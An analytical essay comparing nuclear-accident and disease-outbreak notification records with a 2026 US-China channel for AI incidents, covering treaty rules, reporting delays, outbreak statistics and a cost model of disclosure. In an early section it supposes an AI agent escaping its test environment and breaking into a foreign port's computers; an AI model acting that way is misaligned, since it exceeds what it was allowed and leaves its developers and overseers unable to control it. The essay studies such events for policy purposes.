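# What nuclear and health notification records predict for AI emergency reporting between rivals

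## What would an AI emergency warning between rivals be, and what exists today?

For decades, states have promised to warn one another about dangers that start on their own territory and could spread abroad. The most developed of these promises concern nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. Under the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (the Early Notification Convention), a state must warn other countries when an accident may send radioactive material across a border. Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), which the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised in 2005, a state must tell the WHO about any event that could become an international health emergency. Governments have sometimes kept these promises quickly, sometimes late, and sometimes not at all. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for incidents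 involving artificial intelligence. How well does the nuclear and health record predict whether either government would use it when it had something damaging to admit?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour causes harm or could have done so. It becomes an AI emergency when it endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Baptista and Chen (2026) give a military example in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. An AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network, or launched a military cyber operation, could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to judge whether the other government was behind it. A message explaining that the intrusion was an accident would help greatly if the recipient believed it. But rivals are states that compete for military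 or technological advantage and expect each other to exploit weakness, so they find such messages hard to believe. They also find them hard to send, because a warning admits weakness.

### Notification, domestic reports and joint response

Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escapes its test environment at a company in California and gets into the computers that run a Chinese port. The company may file a domestic incident report with an American regulator, which need not share it with the Chinese government. The American government may then send the Chinese government a notification of what happened. If engineers from the two countries then trade technical details and shut the agent down together, they are carrying out a joint response.

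The phrase "incident reporting" can cover all of this, but the parts are separable. A country can have a strict law on company reports and still tell its rival nothing. Even a government willing to warn its rival can't do so until the company reports the problem or officials find it themselves. The governments that drew up the nuclear notification rules adopted a separate convention on assistance in the same year, so a state with a damaged reactor must warn its neighbours but decides for itself whether to ask for help.

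### The nuclear and health rules

Governments negotiated the Early Notification Convention in the months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. A state must warn others when an accident at a listed kind of facility or activity releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross an international border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state. The list includes reactors, fuel plants, waste sites, the transport of nuclear fuel and several uses of radioactive sources. The duty also covers accidents involving private operators, because the state answers for companies under its jurisdiction. The treaty sets no numerical threshold for significance, so the state where the accident happened is the first to judge it. States don't have to report a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, if there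 is no prospect of a release across a border. They also don't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although they may do so voluntarily.

Once the duty arises, the state must notify "forthwith" the countries that the release may physically affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear matters. It must also notify the IAEA, which passes the news on. The first message gives the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. Further information must follow promptly, as it becomes available:

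- the facility involved, the assumed cause and the likely course of the accident
- the quantity, composition and height of the release
- weather and water conditions, and the results of environmental monitoring
- the protective measures that the state has taken or planned

A neighbouring government needs this information to decide whether to keep people indoors or start testing milk. If an affected state asks for more, the notifying state must answer promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable.

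The IHR have a wider trigger. A state must notify the WHO of any event that may be a "public health emergency of international concern", the WHO's term for an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. Health officials assess the event using a short decision procedure annexed to the rules, and if it qualifies, they have 24 hours to notify the WHO. The 24 hours run from the assessment, not from the first patient, so a slow assessment delays the deadline, though the rules separately expect each country to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. After notifying, the state must keep sending the information it has, such as laboratory results, case and death counts, and the measures it has taken.

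The health rules differ most from the nuclear treaty in how they deal with a government that has said nothing. The WHO may consider reports from other sources, such as a newspaper, a doctors' mailing list or another government. Before acting on such a report, it must ask the state concerned to verify it. The state then has 24 hours to reply or at least acknowledge the request, and to hand over the information it has. If the state turns down the WHO's offer to work together on the event, the WHO can share what it knows with other countries when the risk is large enough to justify it. The Early Notification Convention has no comparable procedure for unofficial reports. Neither set of rules sets a penalty for failing to warn.

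### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel failed to survive the political transition in the United States, mainly because of how the American side had staffed it. This is a discouraging precedent for a new channel, since nobody has yet named its staff.

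Donald Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo's reported remarks covered development and governance in general and did not mention incidents or warnings. Trump confirmed on the flight home that AI guardrails had been on the agenda, but TNW, a technology news site, noted that the two sides did not produce the signed text observers were watching for.

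By July the United States and China were planning to hold talks on the risks of their most powerful models before Xi's visit to Washington in September. These would be the first AI talks under the Trump administration, according to a Reuters report cited in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Informal contacts came first. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* describes a meeting between the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and China's science minister, Yin Hejun, alongside a G20 gathering in North Carolina, and limited exchanges between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese counterparts at a G20 finance meeting.

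After a weekend of talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, Bessent told reporters on Sunday 20 September that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent's reason, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), was that "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important. Chinese state media reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI".

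Trump and Xi met at the White House that Thursday, 24 September. The American side released its list of outcomes, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday, and the Chinese side published its own list of eight on Saturday. Both lists included an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also promised faster work on crisis communication between their armed forces. That promise is separate from the AI channel, and neither list specifies which of the two would cover an AI accident inside a military system.

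On 10 November Bessent returned to the subject in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the governments to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command. He added that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The syndicated report of the speech, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), also notes that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

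The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. A day earlier, *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) had still treated the channel as something the governments had yet to establish. The meeting followed new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips, and George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said that they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China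 leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Even if Trump and Bessent described the conversation accurately, an understanding about human control would not specify when an official should call the other government.

### How the two governments describe the channel

The American and Chinese texts from September are similar enough to suggest common drafting, but they differ in ways that matter. In the American version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries "established" a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange to take place "by November 2026", and agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". In the Chinese version, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables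 and understandings* (2026), they "agree on the establishment" of a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents". The item is seventh on the Chinese list.

The two accounts use different terms for the technology. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout and mentions no such agreement. Trump explained that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", so the American term is apparently a new name for the same technology and does not narrow the channel's scope. But neither text defines an incident, so which incidents the channel covers depends largely on how officials read the term for the technology. Researchers commonly use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human being. An official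 looking for a reason to stay silent could therefore argue that an ordinary commercial model that had broken into a foreign network was not superintelligence. That argument would be weak given Trump's explanation, but a single agreed definition would rule it out.

Descriptions of what should trigger a warning have also shifted. On 20 September Bessent spoke of incidents that could affect national security, a qualification missing from both lists of outcomes. By November he was speaking of "serious" incidents, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) paraphrases him as meaning an incident involving the notifying government's own models. It is unclear which models count as a government's own. If a Chinese company publishes a model for anyone to download and somebody runs it on American servers, either government could say the other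 was responsible for sending the warning. China's account of the leaders' September conversation has a different emphasis. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes its call to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Those words describe criminal use of a model better than loss of control, in which a system acts outside its developer's control and the developer cannot readily stop it.

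### What the public texts leave open

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed at the time of the announcement that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, on the eve of the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes found the public materials no more specific about the threshold, and silent on who would staff the channel and what should follow an alert. Set beside the older rules, the channel looks like this:

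| | Early Notification Convention | IHR | US-China incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Accident that may send a significant radioactive release across a border | Event that may constitute an international health emergency | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents", with no published definition |
| Recipient | States at risk, and the IAEA | WHO | The other government; no office named |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessment | None published; Bessent has spoken of swift notice |
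| Contents | Listed in the treaty | Listed in the rules | None published |
| Duty to answer questions | Promptly, as far as reasonably practicable | First reply within 24 hours | None published |
| Unofficial reports | No procedure in the treaty | WHO may use them and must seek verification | None published |

The most discussed of these gaps is the lack of a notification threshold, a rule for which events a government must report. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that Washington and Beijing have no agreed criteria for deciding which incidents call for a warning, and no common view of how to react when one occurs. As EconoTimes summarises the argument, this means one side could misread a technical event as an attack. The question of how to respond deserves as much attention as the criteria. If Beijing receives a warning that an American agent is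 loose in a Chinese network, it may want to disconnect the network, ask for the agent's technical details or put its own cyber forces on alert. Washington would want to know in advance which of these to expect.

The lack of a duty to answer may be even more serious. In the port example, China might well notice the intrusion before the American government knew of it. China could then usefully ask whether the intrusion was American and whether it was intended. The IHR oblige a government to answer such a question within a day, but nothing published about the AI channel obliges either government to answer. There is also no third party, like the WHO or the IAEA, that could receive a report from elsewhere and ask about it without making an accusation. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, are among those who have proposed regular meetings modelled on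 an existing military forum, which might at least help officials get used to asking.

Lonergan argues that the channel makes better sense as a confidence-building measure. Such measures are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. The channel has no enforcement or verification mechanism and does not restrain either country's AI development, but neither government has presented it as a treaty, so it would be unfair to judge it as a failed one. On Lonergan's reading, vagueness has some advantages, because governments may accept a loose arrangement where they would refuse a strict one. The vagueness also means that a government could stay silent during an emergency without breaking any published rule.

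A rival might also distrust a warning because each government has shown that it can take talk of AI danger for a manoeuvre by the other. In the weeks before the September summit, Trump dismissed fears that AI could threaten human existence as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. The Chinese leadership and Chinese state-backed media treated similar warnings from Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes both reactions and reports that the rhetoric has since cooled.

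### Four differences from accidents and outbreaks

Nuclear and health notification records can guide expectations about AI only to the extent that AI emergencies resemble reactor accidents and epidemics, and they may differ in four ways.

One difference is how easily outsiders can detect an emergency. Radioactive material drifts across borders, where other countries' instruments can pick it up, and infected people travel. A government that hides such an event risks external detection, meaning discovery by someone outside the state or company responsible. An AI system that misbehaves inside a company's own computers may leave nothing for other countries to measure. Al-Sayed notes that some recent intrusions by AI models became known only when the companies reported themselves.

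AI incidents can also be ambiguous. Almost everyone who sees a reactor fire recognizes it as an accident, but an agent that breaks into a foreign network by mistake leaves much the same traces as one sent by a spy agency, so the victim cannot easily tell which it was. The responsible government may not know at first either, and it may hesitate to send a message that reads like a confession.

Military secrecy affects AI more than it affects power stations or hospitals. Lonergan lists intelligence analysis, targeting and command and control among the military tasks AI can improve, and both governments regard the technology as central to their rivalry. A frank warning about a failure in one of those systems would reveal to the other side where the AI is used and how it fails.

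Finally, the facts about an AI emergency will usually be known first to a frontier developer, one of the private companies that train the most capable models. The American and Soviet governments created their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987 to exchange notices about their own actions under arms control agreements, so, as Al-Sayed observes, the sender already had the information. With AI, the US government regulates lightly, only encourages companies to give it access to their models, and has little independent capacity to test or monitor them. An American official might therefore have to learn of an emergency from the company that caused it before being able to warn Beijing.

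## How promptly have governments reported nuclear accidents and outbreaks?

To forecast how governments will report AI emergencies, we need to know how often they have warned other countries about emergencies at home, and how long they took. The evidence comes from a few well-documented emergencies and statistics on several hundred outbreaks. In the four best-known emergencies, the first official word to other countries took between four hours and nearly three months.

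| Emergency | Start | First official word abroad | Time elapsed | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | 26 April 1986, 01:23 Moscow time: explosion | 28 April, about 21:00: Soviet news announcement | About 68 hours | Staff at a Swedish nuclear plant |
| SARS | 16 November 2002: first known case | 11 February 2003: report to the WHO | 87 days | Rumours from southern China |
| Fukushima | 11 March 2011, 05:46 UTC: earthquake | 09:45 UTC: message to the IAEA naming the plant | About 4 hours | The IAEA's earthquake specialists |
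| COVID-19 | First half of December 2019: first known cases | 31 December: public notice in Wuhan; 3 January 2020: information to the WHO | About 4 weeks | Doctors in Wuhan |

The elapsed times are hard to compare directly because a reactor explosion is obvious to everyone at the power station, while an epidemic begins with a patient whose illness looks ordinary. A fairer comparison would measure each delay from when officials knew enough to send a warning.

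### Where the time went

Officials in Moscow heard of the Chernobyl accident within hours, and a government commission reached the area the same evening. The plant's managers caused some of the early confusion by passing on radiation readings that were far too low. But on the afternoon of 27 April the authorities bused out the population of Pripyat, the town beside the plant, and still told no foreign government. The next morning a worker at Forsmark, a nuclear plant in Sweden, set off a radiation alarm, and Swedish officials worked out from the wind that the source lay in the Soviet Union. Soviet officials at first denied knowing of any accident. They made a short announcement that evening, about 31 hours after the evacuation began, so officials in Moscow were responsible for most of the delay.

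The SARS delay is harder to divide between time spent recognising the disease and time spent withholding news of it. Beijing first reported the outbreak to the WHO on 11 February 2003, with 300 cases and 5 deaths, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global Outbreak Reporting* (McAlarnen, Smith and colleagues, 2014). A day earlier, the WHO's Beijing office had received an email about a strange contagious disease in Guangdong, the province where the outbreak began. Provincial investigators had already described the disease in a confidential report in late January, but secrecy rules discouraged local officials from publicising an outbreak before the health ministry did. Doctors therefore took roughly two months to recognise a new disease, and the province and the ministry share the blame for the weeks of silence that followed. Later in February, an infected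 physician travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong, and the disease eventually reached 29 countries.

China's first report on SARS was also far from complete. On 20 April, after a military surgeon had publicly contradicted the official figures, the government raised its count of confirmed cases in Beijing from 37 to 339 and removed the health minister and the city's mayor.

Japan was much faster in 2011, but it did not make the first call. The IAEA (2011) logged the day in its report *IAEA Activities in Response to the Fukushima Accident*:

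- 05:46 UTC: the earthquake struck.
- 06:42: an IAEA specialist warned the agency's duty manager that four Japanese nuclear plants might be damaged.
- 07:21: the duty manager contacted Japan's nuclear regulator.
- 08:45: the IAEA received a formal message from the regulator that mentioned only Onagawa, a different plant.
- 09:39: the IAEA asked weather centres to model a possible release from Fukushima Daiichi.
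- 09:45: a second message from the regulator named Fukushima Daiichi.

The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had told the Japanese government at about 06:42 that the plant had lost power. The news then took about three hours to reach the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna through government officials who were also dealing with a tsunami. Nothing in the sequence suggests an attempt to hide the accident, which would have been hopeless because instruments around the world had recorded the earthquake.

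Japan's later information was less satisfactory. The IAEA's director general flew to Tokyo on 17 March and stressed the need for transparency and timely official information. Prime Minister Naoto Kan promised to make every effort to improve the information Japan sent. TEPCO did not publicly acknowledge until May that reactor fuel had melted down.

According to the IAEA, Japan provided its information on the Fukushima accident under Article 3 of the Early Notification Convention. In the text of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) in "The World and Japan" Database, that article covers accidents that states may report but don't have to. Japan presumably used this voluntary provision for the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl because the release posed little danger to people in other countries.

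For COVID-19, it is fairer to measure the delay from about 27 December 2019, when a hospital doctor in Wuhan reported a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases to the district health authorities. On 30 December, the city's health commission sent internal notices to hospitals. The notices leaked online within hours, and ProMED, an electronic bulletin where doctors and scientists share news of outbreaks, relayed the news abroad. The commission published a statement on 31 December. According to the WHO's chronology, its China office found the statement on the commission's website. The WHO asked Chinese officials for verification on 1 January and received information from them on 3 January. Unless they sent an acknowledgement in between, they missed the IHR's 24-hour deadline for a first reply.

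Local officials were mainly responsible for the silence before 31 December, although Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, later said on state television that he had needed authorisation to disclose such information. The central government played a larger part in the delays in January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus in the first days of the month, but other countries did not get the genome until 11 January, and officials did not publicly confirm human-to-human transmission until 20 January.

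Today's rules applied only to the two later emergencies, in 2011 and 2019. The Early Notification Convention came after Chernobyl, and in 2003 the old version of the IHR required reports of only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty under them to report SARS. Counting from when officials knew, the first official word came faster in 2011 than for Chernobyl, and faster in 2019 than for SARS. The rules may have helped, but two cases are too few to show it, and the internet had also made secrets harder to keep by then.

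### Statistics on outbreaks

*Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer and colleagues, 2010) reviewed all the outbreak reports that the WHO published from 1996 to 2009. For 281 outbreaks, it estimated when the outbreak started, when it was discovered and when the public was first told. The median time from the start of an outbreak was 23 days to discovery and 32 days to public communication. The daily chance that an undiscovered outbreak would be discovered rose by an estimated 7.3 percent a year over the period, and the equivalent chance of public communication rose by 6.2 percent a year. One of the researchers later told MDedge, in *Widespread infection outbreaks pose biggest detection challenge*, that the median time to discovery had fallen from 30 days in 1996 to 14 in 2008, but that nobody had yet proved that faster detection improved the outcome.

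Progress then slowed, more for public communication than for discovery. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) extended the data by five years, to 347 outbreaks. Over the whole period, the median was 20 days to discovery and still 32 to public communication, with another 17 days before the WHO published its own report. Discovery times now improved by 5.5 percent a year and communication times by only 2.5 percent. Delays of more than 117 days in telling the public did become rarer, falling from an average of 2.4 a year to 0.75 after 2007.

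Kluberg and colleagues also sorted the outbreaks by the country's polity score, which runs from −10 for a hereditary monarchy to 10 for a full democracy. They saw no clear trend in either delay on its own. The difference between the two delays, which they did not calculate, is more suggestive:

| Countries by polity score | Median days to discovery | Median days to public communication | Difference |
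|---|---|---|---|
| Most democratic quarter | 17 | 23 | 6 |
| Second quarter | 23.5 | 32 | 8.5 |
| Third quarter | 35 | 47 | 12 |
| Least democratic quarter | 10 | 32.5 | 22.5 |

The least democratic countries discovered outbreaks soonest, but their median times to discovery and to reporting were more than three weeks apart. The table is weak evidence of concealment. We would expect such a gap if those governments were withholding news, and it fits McAlarnen and colleagues' finding that reporting lags are shorter where the press is freer and more people use the internet. But the margins of error are wide, and the difference between the medians does not give the typical gap for a single outbreak. The researchers also counted a hospital visit as a possible date of discovery, so part of the gap may be time doctors spent identifying the disease.

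The same data allow a rough test of whether the revised IHR made a difference. After the rules took effect in June 2007, the daily chance of discovering a still unknown outbreak was 84 percent higher than before. Public communication showed no statistically significant change. When Kluberg and colleagues tried other years as the dividing line, the improvement in discovery was largest for 2005, two years before the rules applied. The shock of SARS, the spread of online surveillance and early preparation for the new rules could all explain that timing. This makes it hard to credit the legal duty itself with much of the improvement, and there is little sign that the duty led anyone to announce an outbreak sooner once they knew of it.

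Neither study measured how long a government took to notify the WHO. The date of public communication is when anyone first mentioned the outbreak publicly, including a local doctor or an automated news scanner. Public health planners now try to measure each stage separately. *Strengthening Outbreak Detection in Africa to Achieve the 7-1-7 Global Framework* (2025) applies a target of 7 days to detect an outbreak, 1 day to notify the authorities and 7 days to respond. Records in that form would show whether a delay came from a slow laboratory or a reluctant ministry, which the older data can't show.

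### Who spoke first

Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues (2012), in *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*, traced the first public report of 266 outbreaks between 1996 and 2009. Governmental sources reported first in 61 percent of cases and nongovernmental sources in 39 percent. The median first report came 23 days after the outbreak began when the source was nongovernmental and 33 days after when it was governmental. This difference could be due to chance, and it nearly disappeared after adjustment for region and period. Governments also became significantly faster over the years.

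WHO staff reported in 2001 that informal sources first identified 65 percent of the outbreaks the WHO recognised. This older figure is quoted more often than that of Mondor and colleagues, who found a lower share. The older figure measures how outbreaks first came to notice, whereas Mondor and colleagues looked for the first public statement and counted hospitals and laboratories, as well as ministries, as government sources. A provincial hospital that announced an outbreak before the national government did would therefore raise the governments' share. Unofficial sources were probably first for between a third and two thirds of the outbreaks in the WHO's records. Both figures are old, and neither measures how often a ministry now tells the WHO something it did not already know.

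*Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compares 322 matched reports from 2003 to 2009 and finds that ProMED published an average of about four days before the WHO. Individual ProMED reports ranged from 54 days ahead to 37 days behind. Some of ProMED's average lead exists because the WHO waits for verification before it publishes.

### Nuclear events

There are no equivalent studies of nuclear accidents, and the IAEA's annual figures are a poor substitute. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025), the agency learned in 2024 of 178 events that involved, or were suspected of involving, nuclear or radiological facilities or activities. That total includes both events reported by national authorities and events the agency learned of through earthquake alerts or the media. Another IAEA report, covering the year to mid-2025, counts 35 events that member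 states communicated through the agency's emergency information system.

The ratio of 35 to 178, about a fifth, is not the share of events that states report, because the two figures cover different periods and an earthquake near an undamaged reactor leaves a government with nothing to report. Neither figure separates notifications the treaty requires from voluntary messages.

More worryingly, many of the emergency contact points that states have named don't confirm the IAEA's regular test messages. Only 42 percent confirmed one in 2024, down from 51 percent the year before. A country that misses a test might respond to a real alert, but the IAEA still can't count on an answer through a warning system that has existed since 1986.

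### Events missing from the data

The outbreak studies use events that the WHO made public, so they exclude any outbreak that a government hid successfully. Kluberg and colleagues also left out laboratory accidents and deliberate releases. Governments have concealed both nuclear accidents and outbreaks, and nobody knows how many cases remain hidden. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium works in the Urals, and the Soviet government did not admit it until 1989. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and officials blamed tainted meat until after the Soviet Union had collapsed. No government has admitted causing the cloud of radioactive ruthenium that drifted over Europe in 2017.

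Known events also include many that governments could report with little harm to themselves. In May 2026 the WHO's director-general thanked the United Kingdom for using the IHR to report a hantavirus outbreak among ship passengers, according to Rev's *World Health Assembly in Geneva*. South Africa had been the first to confirm the virus, so Britain had little to lose by reporting it. The public list of rated nuclear events on an IAEA website includes a case in which a British worker inhaled a small quantity of radioactive material in October 2025. The regulator posted it the following July, but no foreign government needed to know sooner.

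Repeat reports also add to the total. *Global distribution and health impact of infectious disease outbreaks, 1996–2023* counts 3,013 events, including 771 of influenza and 305 of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). Kluberg and colleagues, who left out updates, counted only two MERS outbreaks up to 2014. The first report of a new disease can be very expensive for a country, but other countries learn little from the fiftieth.

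As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 notifiable events occur, of which 80 are routine and 20 would embarrass or harm the government that reported them. Governments report 76 of the routine events and 8 of the other 20, and outsiders later expose a quarter of the 16 that went unreported.

| | Occurred | Reported | Exposed later | Never known | Apparent compliance | True compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
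| Routine | 80 | 76 | 1 | 3 | 99% | 95% |
| Costly | 20 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 73% | 40% |
| All | 100 | 84 | 4 | 12 | 95% | 84% |

A researcher who counted every known event would conclude that governments comply 95 percent of the time. Counting only costly events would still give 73 percent, when the true rate for those events is 40 percent. In general, if governments report a share *r* of events and outsiders expose a share *d* of the unreported ones, apparent compliance is *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*d*). Nobody knows *d*, so the true rate is very uncertain. An apparent rate of 90 percent would mean a true rate of 82 percent if outsiders exposed half of the unreported events, but only 47 percent if they exposed a tenth.

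The distortion is greatest where outsiders can see least. If outsiders exposed only one of the twelve hidden costly events in the example, apparent compliance would rise from 73 to 89 percent with no change in how governments behaved. If AI incidents are harder to see from abroad than reactor accidents, a clean early record for the US-China incident channel would be weak evidence that the two governments were being candid. The formula does not account for governments that may report because they expect exposure. If some do, lower visibility would also reduce true compliance.

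Slow detection can also be mistaken for concealment, which makes governments look less honest than they are. Saudi Arabia announced its first MERS case about three months after the patient sought medical help, and Kluberg and colleagues attribute the delay to the lack of a definitive laboratory diagnosis. In Guinea in 2014, doctors did not at first diagnose Ebola, and several months passed before the government recognised the outbreak. Detection can be slow in well-equipped countries too. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference*, a study of the 2009 influenza pandemic, suggests that faster testing of samples from California might have brought the global alert forward by about a week.

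### Patterns that survive these problems

In all four famous emergencies, an alarm that the government did not control came before its first official report abroad: a radiation monitor in Sweden, an email to the WHO's Beijing office, an earthquake, and leaked hospital notices. Events that stayed hidden are not counterexamples, because they had neither an outside alarm nor an official report. But the choice of famous cases may exaggerate the pattern, since a government that immediately reported a dangerous event and contained it would probably not have become famous for it. Mexico was fairly open about the new influenza in 2009, despite the trade and travel losses that followed. Official sources were also the first to report most of the outbreaks that Mondor and colleagues traced. Governments do volunteer bad news, but there are few clear examples of one volunteering very damaging news that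 nobody else had noticed.

First reports also tend to be incomplete, usually in ways that make the event look smaller. Japan's first message left out the plant that had the accident, and China's early SARS figures for Beijing were too low by a factor of nine. Events that were never reported don't affect this finding, which concerns only what governments said when they did report. Japan's example suggests that omissions happen even without any wish to deceive, because the people closest to an accident are also trying to control it. A government that receives a first warning should therefore expect corrections and not treat a gap as proof of bad faith.

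Even a government that is willing to report may do so late, because the news has to reach it first. TEPCO's news took about three hours to reach the IAEA in Vienna, though nobody had much to gain from delay that day. Officials in Wuhan held back information before China's national government had to decide what to tell the WHO. Each additional office between the people who see the problem and the official authorized to call abroad adds time and gives someone else a chance to decide that the news can wait.

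## What makes a government report when reporting is costly?

When news of an emergency reaches officials with the authority to warn other countries, they can send the warning or keep quiet. A simple model of their choice needs four quantities:

- *c*, the cost to the country once others know of the event, such as lost trade or a rival's gain
- *b*, the value of the help that the country gets by reporting
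- *d*, the extra penalty if others discover that it stayed silent
- *p*, the chance that others discover the event without a report

A government that reports loses *c* − *b*. A government that stays silent loses nothing if the secret holds and *c* + *d* if it gets out. The secret gets out with probability *p*, so the average loss from silence is *p*(*c* + *d*). A government that wants to lose as little as possible on average therefore reports when *p* is greater than (*c* − *b*) / (*c* + *d*).

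Suppose *c* is 10, *b* is 2 and *d* is 5. Reporting leaves the government 8 worse off, and being caught staying silent leaves it 15 worse off, so it reports only if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 8/15, or about 0.53. If the report would go to a rival, which offers no help and exploits what it learns, *b* falls to 0 and *c* might rise to 12. If the government can instead report in confidence, it might be only 4 worse off, as long as the report stays secret.

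| | Net cost of reporting | Cost of discovered silence | Government reports if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 + 5 = 15 | 0.53 |
| News goes to a rival | 12 − 0 = 12 | 12 + 5 = 17 | 0.71 |
| Confidential report | 4 − 2 = 2 | 10 + 5 = 15 | 0.13 |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the four quantities on a common scale, and officials would be guessing at most of them. Only the proportions matter, so doubling *b*, *c* and *d* leaves the threshold unchanged. A government is therefore no more likely to report a bigger disaster unless the size also makes discovery more likely or help more valuable, which may often be the case. *Association between timeliness of detection, notification and response* (2025), a review of 84 outbreaks in Uganda, found that slower notification was associated with fewer cases and deaths, probably because large outbreaks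 prompted faster reports.

### Malani and Laxminarayan's model

*Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) is the best-known formal treatment of this problem. It describes a game between a country that may have an outbreak, its trading partners and the WHO. The country decides how hard to look for outbreaks and whether to report one. If it reports, the WHO sends medical aid and the trading partners impose sanctions to keep the disease out. In the basic version, the country reports if the sanctions cost it no more than the aid is worth. The value of the aid is the number of deaths an epidemic would cause at home, multiplied by the reduction in the chance of an epidemic. If an epidemic would do 100 units of harm and aid cut its probability from 50 to 20 percent, the country would report as long as the sanctions did no more than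 30 units of harm.

Their model has no penalty for being caught staying silent, partly because other governments would find it distasteful to punish a country already suffering an epidemic. Silence still hurts a country, because trading partners suspect it may have missed or hidden an outbreak and restrict trade even when it has reported nothing. Vietnam, for example, banned poultry from 16 countries in 2005 as a precaution against bird flu. A country already under some restrictions has less to lose by reporting. In the basic case above, a government certain it would never be found out would still report if its losses from suspicion alone exceeded 8. But this works only if the rival's restrictions after an honest report replace those it imposed on suspicion, rather than adding to them.

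Malani and Laxminarayan also show that better tests can reduce reporting. When a positive result is more reliable, trading partners react to it more harshly, and when a country with good tests reports nothing, they worry less. Both changes make silence more attractive. The published version, *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011), keeps this result as a possibility and adds that informal sources such as rumours are less likely to discourage disclosure. The four-term model misses this effect because it treats *c* as fixed. It also assumes that the government knows about the event, whereas in Malani and Laxminarayan's game a government that does not intend to report has no reason to look for one.

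### The cost of being known

Other countries can punish a government severely for reporting. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its South American neighbours immediately banned its food. Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, which Malani and Laxminarayan estimate was far more than the epidemic cost it in health and productivity.

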